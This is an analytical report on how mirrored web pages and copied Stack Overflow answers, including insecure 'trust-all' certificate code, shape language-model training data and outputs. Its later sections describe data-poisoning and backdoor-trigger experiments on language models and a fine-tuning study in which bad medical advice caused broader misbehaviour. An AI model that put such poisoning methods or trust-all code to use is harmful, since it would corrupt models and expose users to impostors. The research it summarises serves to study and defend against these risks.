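Format explains only a small part of DCLM-fasttext's benchmark gain, however. Wettig and colleagues trained new models on random pages, sampled to match the proportions of topics and formats that each filter had chosen. This reproduced 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's average gain but only 35 percent of DCLM-fasttext's. Matching the format proportions alone reproduced 16 percent of DCLM-fasttext's gain. Most of its gain came from choosing particular pages within each category.

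Those pages could be more accurate than the rest, but we can't tell from the study because its categories don't record factual errors. DCLM-fasttext scores a page based on its words and pairs of neighbouring words, so, like an embedding, it could give similar scores to bad advice and a warning against that advice.

What counts as quality also depends on the benchmark. The best mixture Wettig and colleagues found for MMLU had more science, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. The best one for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had many more tutorials and more pages about hobbies and fashion.

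The same problem came up when hankcs asked in *Comparison with DCLM-baseline* how TxT360 compared with that corpus. One of TxT360's developers replied that, after about 800 billion tokens, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored about 36 on MMLU, while one trained on TxT360 scored close to chance. The two models scored similarly on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. The developer thought DCLM's classifier favoured simpler text that resembled instructions, while TxT360 kept more unusual material.

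Averages like these help in choosing a corpus, but they can't reveal one piece of bad advice. A filter could keep all twenty copies of the certificate answer without lowering scores on MMLU or HellaSwag. A more relevant test would be to compare the scores from Olmo 3's classifier with readers' votes on a large sample of Stack Overflow answers. If the classifier scored answers with a vote total of −3 as highly as answers with a total of 50, it would be a poor substitute for votes.

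Quality scores have more effect when developers use them to repeat pages. Within each topic, the Olmo 3 team divided pages into 20 quality levels and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. In the team's example, the bottom 40 percent of pages are removed and the top 5 percent appear seven times. The team didn't sort pages by format, so question-and-answer pages could take up more of the top level in a topic such as software development. The team also gave that topic, among others, much more weight.

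If deduplication left 15 copies of the certificate answer, as it might with random shards, the model could train on the answer 105 times or not at all. The number would probably fall between the two, because near-identical pages don't always get similar scores. Zyphra, an AI company, found that quality scores within one cluster of duplicates in DCLM ranged from about 0.04 to 0.2. Small differences in the text around the answer could therefore determine which mirrors a developer deletes and which ones the model trains on seven times.

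## Insecure code: when votes were a poor guide to begin with

Readers' votes were a poor guide on security questions, so replacing them with copy counts or classifier scores does less harm there than where votes were a good guide. Researchers who checked code on Stack Overflow found that insecure answers scored about as well as secure ones, and that most of the warnings were in the comments.

The certificate answer in the earlier example has a score of minus three, but real answers that switch off the certificate check have often been popular. The example therefore makes the voting system look better than it was.

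### How an app comes to accept any certificate

When a banking app connects to the bank's server, the server sends its certificate. The app should check that an organisation it trusts issued the certificate and that the certificate belongs to the bank. In Java, the language of many Android apps, a component called a trust manager makes the first check. If it finds a problem, it raises an error and the app breaks off the connection; without an error, the connection goes ahead.

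The insecure fix replaces the standard trust manager with one whose checking steps are empty. An empty step never raises an error, so the app accepts every certificate, including one an attacker made. Some versions also disable the second check by accepting any server name.

The app still encrypts its messages, but it may be encrypting them for an impostor, such as someone who controls a café's wifi and passes the messages on to the real bank so that nobody notices.

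Developers can have an innocent reason for wanting this code. A test server often has a home-made certificate that the standard check rejects. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier study in which developers had switched off the protection for testing and forgotten to turn it back on.

### How far the code spread

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues studied how much insecure code from Stack Overflow had reached apps. They collected 3,834 different pieces of security-related code from Android questions and answers, hand-labelled the 1,360 that came from answers, and trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier marked about 30 percent of the collection as insecure. The researchers then searched 1.3 million free apps from Google's app store for matching code.

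About 15.4 percent of the apps contained security code that matched Stack Overflow, and 97.9 percent of those, or 196,403 apps, contained at least one insecure piece. One such piece, an empty trust manager, appeared in 180,388 of them.

I would treat that last number with caution. Empty steps give the software almost nothing to compare, so the researchers matched them by name, and every Java trust manager uses the same names. An app would probably match even if its developer had written the code independently or found it on another site. The other insecure pieces appeared in 43,941 apps. That is better evidence of copying, although the researchers couldn't prove where any of the code came from.

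The insecure connection code matched code from questions in 182,659 apps and code from answers in only 22,040, with some apps in both groups. People often post code in a question because it's giving them trouble, and readers vote for a question if it is clear and well researched. A question with a score of 40 may contain dangerous code that nobody meant to recommend. Most mirrors copy the question along with the answers, so a model can learn from that code too.

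### What votes and accepted marks missed

Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test of votes in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* They searched Stack Overflow for Java security code that appeared in more than one place, and labelled 8,690 pieces by hand as secure, insecure or irrelevant. This gave them 1,429 security-related answers, and 45 percent of them were insecure. The figure was 70 percent for answers about secure connections, the category that includes certificate checks.

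| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 785 | 644 |
| Average score | 5 | 14 |
| Average score, secure connections only | 7 | 18 |
| Average number of comments | 2 | 3 |
| Average views of the discussion | About 19,000 | About 37,000 |
| Share that askers accepted | 38% | 37% |

Insecure answers had a higher average score than secure ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.97). The test compares the answers' ranks rather than their averages, so a few very popular insecure answers probably pulled up the average while typical secure and insecure answers had similar scores. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues had found a small difference in the other direction, with averages of 4.8 for secure answers and 4.4 for insecure ones. A reader couldn't have used scores to pick out the secure answers in either study.

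The accepted mark was no better a guide to security than votes. Of the 1,429 answers, 54.9 percent were secure, compared with 55.4 percent of the accepted answers.

An author's reputation on the site was a slightly better guide to whether an answer was secure. Among answers by people with at least 20,000 reputation points, which users earn mainly through upvotes, 34 percent were insecure, which is lower than 45 percent but still about one in three. Fischer, Wang and colleagues point out that users can earn these points on subjects unrelated to security.

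A likely explanation is that voters judge what they can see. Somebody with a certificate error tries the fix, the error goes away, and they vote for the answer. The harm comes later, if at all, and usually to the people who use the app. The researchers also thought that many users voted for the trust-all code because it was simple and made the error disappear.

Votes probably work better for mistakes that readers notice, such as code that crashes. These studies didn't test that, because they covered only security. They were also limited to Java, and the 2019 sample left out code that appeared just once. But a developer who had kept the votes and discarded every answer with a negative score would still have kept a great deal of insecure code.

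Votes may even help such code spread. *How Do Developers Reuse StackOverflow Answers in Their GitHub Projects?* (Chen, Zhao and Meng) examined 130 discussions that programmers had cited in their own Java code. The answers programmers reused tended to have higher scores than others in the same discussion. They were also older and longer, so their scores may not be why programmers chose them. Programmers copied the answer's code in full in only 40 of 430 cases. In the rest, they took part of it, changed it or wrote their own version.

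### Where the warnings were

Fischer, Wang and colleagues also looked for warnings on the largest group of insecure answers in their sample, 32 near-identical copies of the trust-all code. One answer included a warning not to use the code in a finished product, six had at least one comment about the danger, and 25 had no warning. Askers had accepted 13 of the 32.

If a mirror copied all 32 answers without their comments, the number with no warning would rise from 25 to 31. The mirror would remove nearly every warning, but most of the answers never had one, so even a perfect copy of Stack Overflow would have given a model most of this code without a warning.

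Popular answers seem more likely to attract warnings. In the Android study, insecure answers with a security warning had an average score of 15.5, compared with 6.2 for those without one. The pages with warnings also had more views, so more people who understood the danger may have seen them. Copies of the best-known answers could therefore lose the most when a mirror drops the comments.

The same study found that apps contained code with warnings *more* often than code without them. This suggests that many developers didn't read the comments or ignored them, though they may also have found the code somewhere that didn't show the comments. Popularity could explain both the warnings and the copying, so the finding doesn't mean that warnings encourage copying.

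Comments can also point out outdated advice. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) collected 52,177 answers that had a comment containing a word like "obsolete" or "deprecated". About 44 percent were accepted answers. The researchers then checked a sample by hand until they had confirmed that 669 were out of date.

People had updated the answer in only 20.5 percent of these cases and added a new answer in 6.3 percent, taking 118 days on average. But in 44.8 percent of cases, a comment below the answer already contained an up-to-date solution, so a reader of the original page could often find the correction.

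In 58.4 percent of the larger collection, the objecting comment appeared within 24 hours of the answer, so the advice was probably already out of date when its author posted it. A mirror that copied answers and their comments a day later would have included more than half of these objections. One that copied within a minute, as a Super User member saw a site do with a question, would have missed nearly all of them.

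The researchers found their sample through comments, so these figures can't show how many outdated answers nobody objected to. Without relying on comments, they also searched for answers that mention an RFC, a numbered document that often sets a technical standard for the internet. In 10,793 answers the document had since been replaced, and only 611 of those answers had been updated to mention the new one. However, about 64 percent of the 669 outdated answers could still help readers with older software who knew which version the advice applied to.

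When somebody repairs an answer, existing copies don't change. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) describes a piece of code from January 2013 with three security weaknesses. All three remained in December 2018, and an edit in July 2020 removed two. A mirror's copy or a Common Crawl snapshot from 2019 would still have all three.

Jallow and Bugiel repeated six studies of Stack Overflow code with newer data, and four gave significantly different results. The two whose findings still held were both about the misuse of Java's security tools, and one was the Android study by Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues. The problem of insecure Java code therefore persisted. Jallow and Bugiel also found that a growing share of comments on the site concerned security, so a mirror that drops comments loses more warnings than it once did.

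Votes mostly reflect whether an answer solved the reader's immediate problem, while security corrections often appear in comments and edits. A mirror that drops the score of an answer about certificates therefore loses little that would have protected anyone, but dropping the comments or missing a later edit can remove the only warning that the code is unsafe.

### Copying before language models

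Programmers were copying code between sites and losing track of where it came from long before anyone trained a chatbot on it. *Stack Overflow: A Code Laundering Platform?* (An, Mlouki and colleagues, 2017) examined 399 Android apps that the researchers already knew had licence problems, and found 232 pieces of code in 62 apps that had appeared on Stack Overflow first. None of the files credited the site. The researchers wrote to 23 developers, and all six who replied said they had copied code from Stack Overflow. One had assumed that everything there was in the public domain.

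Code also moved from apps to Stack Overflow. An and colleagues found 126 pieces that appeared in one app, then on Stack Overflow, and then in a second app, typically 16 months after the first. In 12 cases the two apps used different licences. They called this "code laundering" because the original licence terms could be lost. The second developer might have copied directly from the first app, so the route through Stack Overflow is likely but unproven.

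Their concern was copyright, but unsafe code can lose its warnings in the same way. Code from Stack Overflow also stayed in the apps for a median of 471 days and a maximum of more than four years. Apps like these have public source code, so a model could learn a bad answer from an app as well as from a mirror. The app's copy would probably lack both the votes and the comments.

*Code Duplication on Stack Overflow* (Baltes and Treude, 2020) examines code copied within the site. One piece of Java code for checking a server's certificate came from Google's official Android tutorial, and users had pasted it into Stack Overflow at least 14 times over more than four years. Baltes and Treude point out that if Google corrected the tutorial, somebody would have to find and edit every copy by hand, and Stack Overflow limits how fast a user can make those edits. They don't suggest that this code was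 unsafe, and they didn't check whether any copy had missed a correction.

Exact copying was fairly uncommon. Of nearly 44 million different blocks of code on the site, 2.1 percent appeared in more than one discussion. But some users copied a lot. One person posted most of the 31 copies of a spreadsheet macro, then rejected an edit that would have linked a later copy to the first.

In the sample that Fischer, Wang and colleagues studied, insecure code had slightly more copies than secure code, at 3.8 per group compared with 3.0. Some users reused their answers to earn points. One well-regarded Android expert had posted nine pieces of insecure code, apparently without knowing it was dangerous.

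Mirrors multiply code that is already repeated within Stack Overflow. If twenty mirrors each copied the 32 trust-all answers, the web would have 640 more pages with nearly the same code. MinHash would seldom match pages about different questions, so deduplication that kept only one copy of each page could still leave the code in the training data 32 times.

### Flaws in code from language models

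Language models write code with some of the same flaws. In an early study, *Just another copy and paste?*, Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) gave security-related Java questions from Stack Overflow to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and compared its code with the answers people wrote. They used a program called CodeQL to search 108 pieces of code from each source for known weaknesses.

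The study found 248 weaknesses in the model's code and 302 in the Stack Overflow answers. At least one weakness appeared in 87 of the model's 108 snippets and 83 of the 108 from Stack Overflow. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions about security. Faulty certificate checks appeared 13 times in the model's code and 12 times in the Stack Overflow answers.

The details only weakly support the impression that the model learned its flaws from Stack Overflow. The researchers compared the types of weakness in each pair and found only 25 percent in both. The model wrote passwords or keys directly into the code more often than people did, and its code included eight endless loops where the human answers had none. One mistake with random numbers appeared 16 times in the human answers but never in the model's code. The model could have learned a flaw from a different answer,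 so the small overlap doesn't rule out Stack Overflow as a source. Shared flaws don't prove copying either, since people and models can both take the same shortcut.

Newer models do better, but they still write a lot of insecure code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 119 short programming tasks in five languages. Each model tried every task 100 times, for a total of 380,800 programs. The researchers ran each program twice, once to see whether it worked and once with an input designed to exploit a particular weakness. Like many ordinary requests, the instructions didn't mention security.

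Among the newest flagship models in the study, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-4o, the flagship OpenAI released in 2024, it was 30 percent. In every model family, newer models produced more code that was both working and secure than older ones did. Models released since the study may have improved further.

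*SecureForge* (2026) reports that leading models told to write secure code still produced vulnerable code more than 13 percent of the time, even with guidelines from a code checker in the prompt. Automatically improved instructions cut the rate of weaknesses by up to 48 percent. The tasks differed from those of Santos de Moura and colleagues, so the two 13 percent figures aren't comparable.

Models also frequently defaulted to outdated or insecure practices in research cited by *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026). These practices could come from old Stack Overflow answers, but also from old manuals and the code of old programs. None of these studies traces a flaw to a particular answer or looks at answer mirrors. They establish that the flaws exist in both Stack Overflow answers and code written by models, but not how they got from one to the other.

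Santos de Moura and colleagues found one cause of insecure code that is unrelated to mirrors. The instructions for some Python tasks already included an unsafe tool for reading data files. About 80 percent of the working programs in that category were insecure, mostly because the models used the tool they had been given. In JavaScript, where the usual tool is safe by default, none were insecure. A search assistant that reads a mirrored answer might reuse its unsafe code in the same way.

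Programmers' tools can also prevent a flaw. Many websites give a logged-in user a digitally signed pass, and the site's code should accept only one particular signing method. In Go, 73 percent of the working programs in this category were insecure, compared with 4 percent in Python. The Python tool won't run unless the programmer names the signing method. A Stack Overflow answer that left it out would fail for everyone who tried it, so here readers would probably vote for the safe answer.

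## How much false text changes a model: medical and factual experiments

Nobody appears to have measured how many mirrored copies of a bad answer it takes to change a model's output, but researchers have tested the effect of deliberately adding false text to training data. In some experiments, a few hundred documents were enough to change the model, while in others the false claim had to appear about as often as the true one. Much of the difference comes from what else the training data contained on the same question.

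### Medical misinformation at one token in 100,000

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues altered The Pile, a public collection of training text. TechSpot reported that the 60 medical topics they chose came up in about 4.5 percent of The Pile's documents. In some versions, they replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the relevant text in one field, such as neurosurgery, with misinformation. Models trained on these versions produced more false claims about the targeted topics.

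The researchers then reduced the misinformation to 0.001 percent of the training data, or one token in 100,000, and more than 7 percent of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. A model trained on unaltered text also makes medical mistakes, so that figure alone doesn't show how much the misinformation contributed. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, give a more useful figure, a 4.8 percent increase in harmful answers at the same level of misinformation.

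Five standard medical benchmarks didn't reveal the damage. The altered models did about as well on them as the unaltered ones, probably because an average can hide a few bad answers. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good replies, didn't repair the damage. The researchers had more success with a program that compares medical claims in a model's output with a database of established medical relationships. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, the program caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content in a simulation.

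A tiny share of a whole corpus can be a much larger share of the text on one subject. On average, each of the 60 topics appeared in 0.075 percent of the documents. If all the false text at the lowest dose had been about one average topic, there would have been very roughly one false document for every 75 that mentioned it. Most of those 75 would mention the topic only in passing, and few would answer the exact question the false document got wrong. True and false answers to that question could therefore be much closer in number.

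Alber and colleagues estimated that it would take 40,000 articles to reach the same proportion of false text in the training data of Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. That is far more than twenty mirrors of one answer. But the estimate assumes that the amount of false text must grow in proportion to the corpus to have the same effect, and later experiments give reasons to doubt this.

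### Forty short texts, repeated

Graf and colleagues also varied the dose in pretraining, using their slanted text about rival companies. For each pair, such as Boeing and Airbus, they took 40 short questions and answers that favoured one company and repeated them until they made up a chosen share of the training tokens. They then measured how often the model preferred the favoured company on questions that weren't in the training data. Without the slanted text, models preferred it slightly more than half the time. The table shows the increase in percentage points:

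| Share of training tokens | 65M model, after pretraining | 65M model, after instruction tuning | 1.3B model, after pretraining | 1.3B model, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lowest dose, pretraining shifted the larger model almost four times as much as the smaller one. The larger model trained on 20 times as much text, so the same share amounted to about 520,000 slanted tokens, compared with 26,000 for the smaller one. This suggests that the number of repetitions matters as well as the share, though model size could also explain the difference.

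Instruction tuning removed most of the larger model's shift at every dose, but didn't help in the medical experiment. Alber and colleagues looked for false medical statements, while Graf and colleagues tested a preference between two companies, which usually has no correct answer for the rest of the corpus to repeat.

Repeating a few short texts is closer to what mirrors do than writing thousands of new articles is. But even the lowest dose involved far more repetition than one mirrored answer would get. In the training data for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, each of the 40 texts must have appeared hundreds of times.

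### When true and false statements compete

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 well-established facts. Each fact had a plausible wrong version, such as "ball" instead of "puck" for the rubber object that hockey players hit. The passages imitated news, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other kinds of writing. The researchers set the share of passages containing the wrong version at 10, 50, 90 or 100 percent.

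When 10 percent of the passages were false, the models gave the wrong answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. At 50 percent the rate was 27 to 33 percent, and at 90 percent or more it was over 55 percent, with a peak of about 64 percent in the largest model. Typically, another 25 to 35 percent of answers matched neither the true nor the false version. Excluding those answers, the wrong ones make up between 7 and 14 percent of the total when 10 percent of the passages were false, and between 36 and 51 percent when half were. The answers therefore roughly followed the share of false passages in the new text, even though the original pretraining data had almost certainly included the correct facts many times.

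This treatment was very concentrated, because the new text contained only these facts. Long training on it also seems to have damaged the models in other ways. When asked to justify a wrong answer, models from early in the training gave coherent false explanations, but later ones produced repetitive or fragmented text. HellaSwag scores fell sharply, while scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, mostly stayed the same. One standard test therefore detected a problem, but a lower HellaSwag score doesn't show which facts have changed.

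The damage was weaker but still present when the researchers asked the same questions in Russian. The models gave fewer correct answers as training went on, but they gave unclear answers more often than the planted one. A bad answer learned from English mirrors could therefore affect users in other languages, though probably less.

### Correct answers and wrong decisions

Further training can make a model worse at other tasks even when every statement in it is true. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, controlled for this by training matched pairs of models. One model in each pair learned from false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and the other learned from true statements in the same positions. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 4.4 points lower on MMLU after training on false capitals. The matching model trained on true statements lost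 almost as much, and the 0.3-point difference was too small to rule out chance.

The ratio of false to true statements strongly affected two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Their training text included 465 true statements about each capital. When the researchers added 500 false ones for certain countries, each model preferred the false capital in 18 of 33 cases. With 1,000 false statements, both models preferred it in every case. A test that only compares how likely two answers are can shift this sharply once false statements clearly outnumber true ones. The false statements made up a large share of the training text, about 21 percent of the tokens when there were 500 and 35 percent when there were 1,000.

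The researchers then tested whether a model that gives a false answer also acts on it. They built a game with eight cards, each naming a capital. A fixed program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities, and picks the card that best fits the replies. One wrong reply isn't enough to change the pick. Four of the eight models they tested at the dose of 1,000 false statements show the range of results:

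| Model | Preferred the false capital when asked directly | Game picks of the false capital, after true training | Game picks of the false capital, after false training | Game accuracy, true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Kimi Linear, 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

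The models nearly always favoured the false capital when asked directly, but their replies led to it in only a minority of games. Accuracy often fell by more than false picks rose, because when some replies fit the true capital and others fit the false one, together they can point to a third city. Picks could also switch to the false capital when the model still preferred the true one if asked directly. This was the case on 26 of the 63 boards where the smallest model's picks switched from the true capital to the false one at the dose of 500.

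Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair the damage by training small Qwen models on the correct facts. The result depended on how the false statements had got in:

- Where they had *replaced* the true statements, correction brought back the right answer in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons. But accuracy in the game was only 10.8 percent, slightly below the 12.5 percent expected from random picks. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4 percent after the same correction.
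- Where they had appeared *beside* the true statements, correction brought direct comparisons to 98.8 percent. Game accuracy went from 88.8 to 82.7 percent, so most of the ability to decide correctly was still there.

Mirrors add pages to the web without removing other pages, so the milder result probably applies better to most mirrored answers. The severe result may apply better when the bad answer is the only text on a question.

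A second experiment used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 of them had been charged over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 passages from the false posts, which made up 1.76 percent of the training tokens. In three runs of 12 questions each, the trained models claimed there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. A run with only 25 false passages produced the claim in 6 of 12 answers, about the same as the matching run with 100, but a single run can't establish how the number of false passages affects the result.

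Only seven of the 15 false answers repeated the number 183. Others put the number of people arrested for arson at 13 or 133. Searching a model's output for the exact wording of a copied answer could similarly miss errors. For example, a model that had learned from the certificate answer might switch off the certificate check with different code.

### Why 250 documents can be enough for a trigger

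The most quoted number in this field is 250 documents, which seems few enough for a widely copied answer to change a model. It comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into the training text. Each altered document contained a rare phrase followed by random gibberish. A successful attack would make the model write gibberish after that phrase and behave normally otherwise.

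The attack's success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

This doesn't carry over directly to false advice, because ordinary text has almost nothing to teach a model about what follows the trigger phrase. Suppose a model simply reproduces the frequencies in its training text. If f passages answer a question falsely and t passages answer it correctly, the chance of a false answer is

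P(false) = f / (f + t).

For a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else, t is zero, so the result is 1 however much ordinary text the developer adds. For the capital of France, t is huge and grows with the corpus, so 250 false documents would make little difference. The formula leaves out how much repetition a model needs before it learns anything. The failure with 100 documents shows that this minimum can matter even when no other text competes with the false documents.

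Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing code with hidden flaws. Earlier research found such behaviour harder to induce than gibberish.

False facts may also last longer than responses to triggers. When Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. But when Tian and Rizoiu trained their Qwen models further on text that left out the affected countries, false capitals rose from 121 to 146 of 165 answers. Only training on the correct capitals suppressed them. If the same is true of mirrored advice, adding unrelated text to a corpus wouldn't remove a bad answer the model had already learned.

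### Bad advice and wider misbehaviour

False advice can also affect a model's answers on other subjects. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues gave finished chat models a short round of extra training, called fine-tuning, on bad medical advice. Some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine.

The closest known pretraining result comes from Alber and colleagues, whose altered models also produced more harmful content on medical topics the researchers hadn't targeted. But that effect stayed within medicine, and no known pretraining experiment has produced general misbehaviour from a small amount of bad advice. Fine-tuning is a much stronger intervention because all of the training text can be bad advice. In pretraining, a mirrored answer is one page among billions, most of them unrelated to advice, so it is unlikely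 to change a model's general behaviour.

### Which mirrored answers are most exposed

If the ratio of false to true statements matters, mirrors are most dangerous for obscure questions with one widely copied answer. This is an inference, because none of these experiments used mirrors or varied how well known a question was while keeping the number of false copies fixed.

Suppose 15 copies of a wrong answer remain after deduplication, as they might in Olmo 3. If 1,500 other pages answer the question correctly, the frequency formula gives a 1 percent chance of a false answer. If the only other source is one page of a manual, the formula gives 94 percent. The certificate answer probably falls somewhere in between, because official documentation contradicts it but a lot of other insecure code on Stack Overflow supports it.

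Identical errors are also more dangerous than varied ones. Suppose three pages give the right answer to a question and 15 give wrong ones. If the 15 are copies of one page, the formula gives their shared answer 83 percent and the right one 17 percent. If each of the 15 had a different wrong answer, each wrong answer would get about 6 percent, and the right one would be the most likely at 17 percent.

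Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found some support for this distinction. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared with one correct and one wrong solution. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50 percent of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59 percent, though smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got 44 to 49 percent, so models of every size treated the two about equally. In another part of the study, the models slightly favoured the correct solution over one consistent error, so consistency isn't the whole explanation. A false rule applied to many problems also differs from one answer repeated on many mirror sites, but in both cases the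 errors agree, which seems to be what matters most.

There is less direct evidence on rare facts. Krestnikov cites earlier research in which models answered more accurately on facts that appeared more often in their training data. This is consistent with the inference that false text changes a model's answers more easily when the model has learned little about the subject. But Churina and colleagues found that the same amount of false text shifted common, concrete facts more than specialised ones, so rare facts don't seem to be inherently easier to corrupt. They may still be more exposed on the web, where there may be no correct statements of an obscure fact to offset the false ones, compared with thousands for a common fact.

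An answer needs enough copies to affect a model, even when the training data contains no competing answer. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts, varying the number of documents per fact. The model accepted them 8 percent of the time after one document per fact, 28 percent after 100, and 32 percent after 500. Most of the increase came within the first 100 documents. The training run was short and contained only these documents, so the same number spread through a corpus of billions would probably have less effect.

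With upweighting in Olmo 3, a model could train on the same mirrored answer 105 times, close to the 100 documents that failed in the trigger experiment. The comparison is loose because a model may learn a short answer more easily than a switch to gibberish, but may learn less from exact repeats than from documents with different wording.

The backdated PhysicsForums posts could be worse than most mirrored answers, because many may have been the only reply to their question. Obscure Stack Overflow questions have a similar weakness, because they have fewer readers who might vote down a bad answer or add a warning. Chatbot users probably ask each of these questions rarely, but there are a great many of them, and a user who asks one may have nowhere else to check the answer.

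## Tracing errors back to copied pages: a nonsense phrase, state media and OLMoTrace

Someone who notices an error in a finished model's answers has to work backwards to the pages it came from, whereas researchers running a training experiment know which false text they added. Researchers have tried working backwards from a meaningless scientific phrase and from government news articles, and a public tool now automates part of the work. Nobody appears to have tried it with answer mirrors, but the same methods would work.

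### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a nonsense phrase that sounds like a real laboratory technique, scanning electron microscopy. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two unrelated accidents.

The first accident involved two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitised them read across two columns and joined "vegetative" on the left to "electron" on the right. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reproduces a 1959 page where "vegetative cell wall" is next to "electron microscopy". The second accident was probably a mistranslation. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in English in 2017 and 2019, and the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

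The phrase became more common in the 2020s. A Russian chemist pointed it out in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site where scientists discuss published papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent research, then found more examples, mostly in papers with authors from Iran. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase. Springer Nature had retracted one of them. Elsevier at first defended another, saying the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose from bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

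Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced it, but the older GPT-2 and BERT didn't. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still had the error.

The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's secret training data for the phrase, so they compared what was known about each model's data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. That is a reasonable guess, but GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, so GPT-2 might have failed the test even if it had trained on the same pages.

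A model that completes a snippet this way has probably memorised the passage, but it might never use the phrase when someone asks how to photograph a cell. The test also can't show that language models put the phrase into the 22 papers. Two of those papers are older than GPT-3, and other researchers may have copied the phrase or repeated the Farsi mistake.

No published test appears to cover models newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so it's unclear whether current models still produce the phrase. A new test would be harder to interpret because a model could have learned the phrase from the many articles about the mistake that are now online. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter for the phrase would delete these articles along with the errors.

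A rare phrase is much easier to trace than ordinary bad advice. But even the nonsense phrase seems to have arisen twice independently, so two texts can share odd wording without one being a copy of the other. It is far harder to tell whether the certificate answer was copied, since thousands of programmers could have written the same line of code.

### State media in open corpora

State media are news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. Their articles are usually free to read and often republished. Researchers have studied these articles in training data more thoroughly than any other kind of copied text.

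In October 2026, Li, Haider and colleagues searched FineWeb and FineWeb2 for pages from 1,183 state media web addresses. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, including 79 million in English (*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, 2026).

Many of these were the same article from different crawls, because FineWeb removes copies only within each crawl. Keeping only the latest version from each web address cut the English total from 79 million to 21 million. The researchers checked 3,000 articles with repeated addresses and found that 59 percent were identical, while the rest differed slightly in headers, footers or layout. The total for other languages fell only from 39 million to 37 million, probably because FineWeb2's developers had already removed copies across crawls.

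A count of mirror pages would need both totals. The larger measures how much of this text a model trains on, and the smaller measures how many different pages there are.

State media made up 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the pages in each English crawl, but 17.8 percent of all Uyghur pages. Within English state media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. These figures apply 2025 labels to every year. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent. The researchers attribute the final jump, which began in 2024, to publishers blocking crawlers. The number of pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less.

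The same could happen with copied answers. If a question-and-answer site blocks crawlers and its mirrors don't, the mirrors will supply a growing share of the answers in new crawls, even if nobody makes another copy.

Searching by web address misses text that has spread to other sites. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched by wording instead. They compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content.

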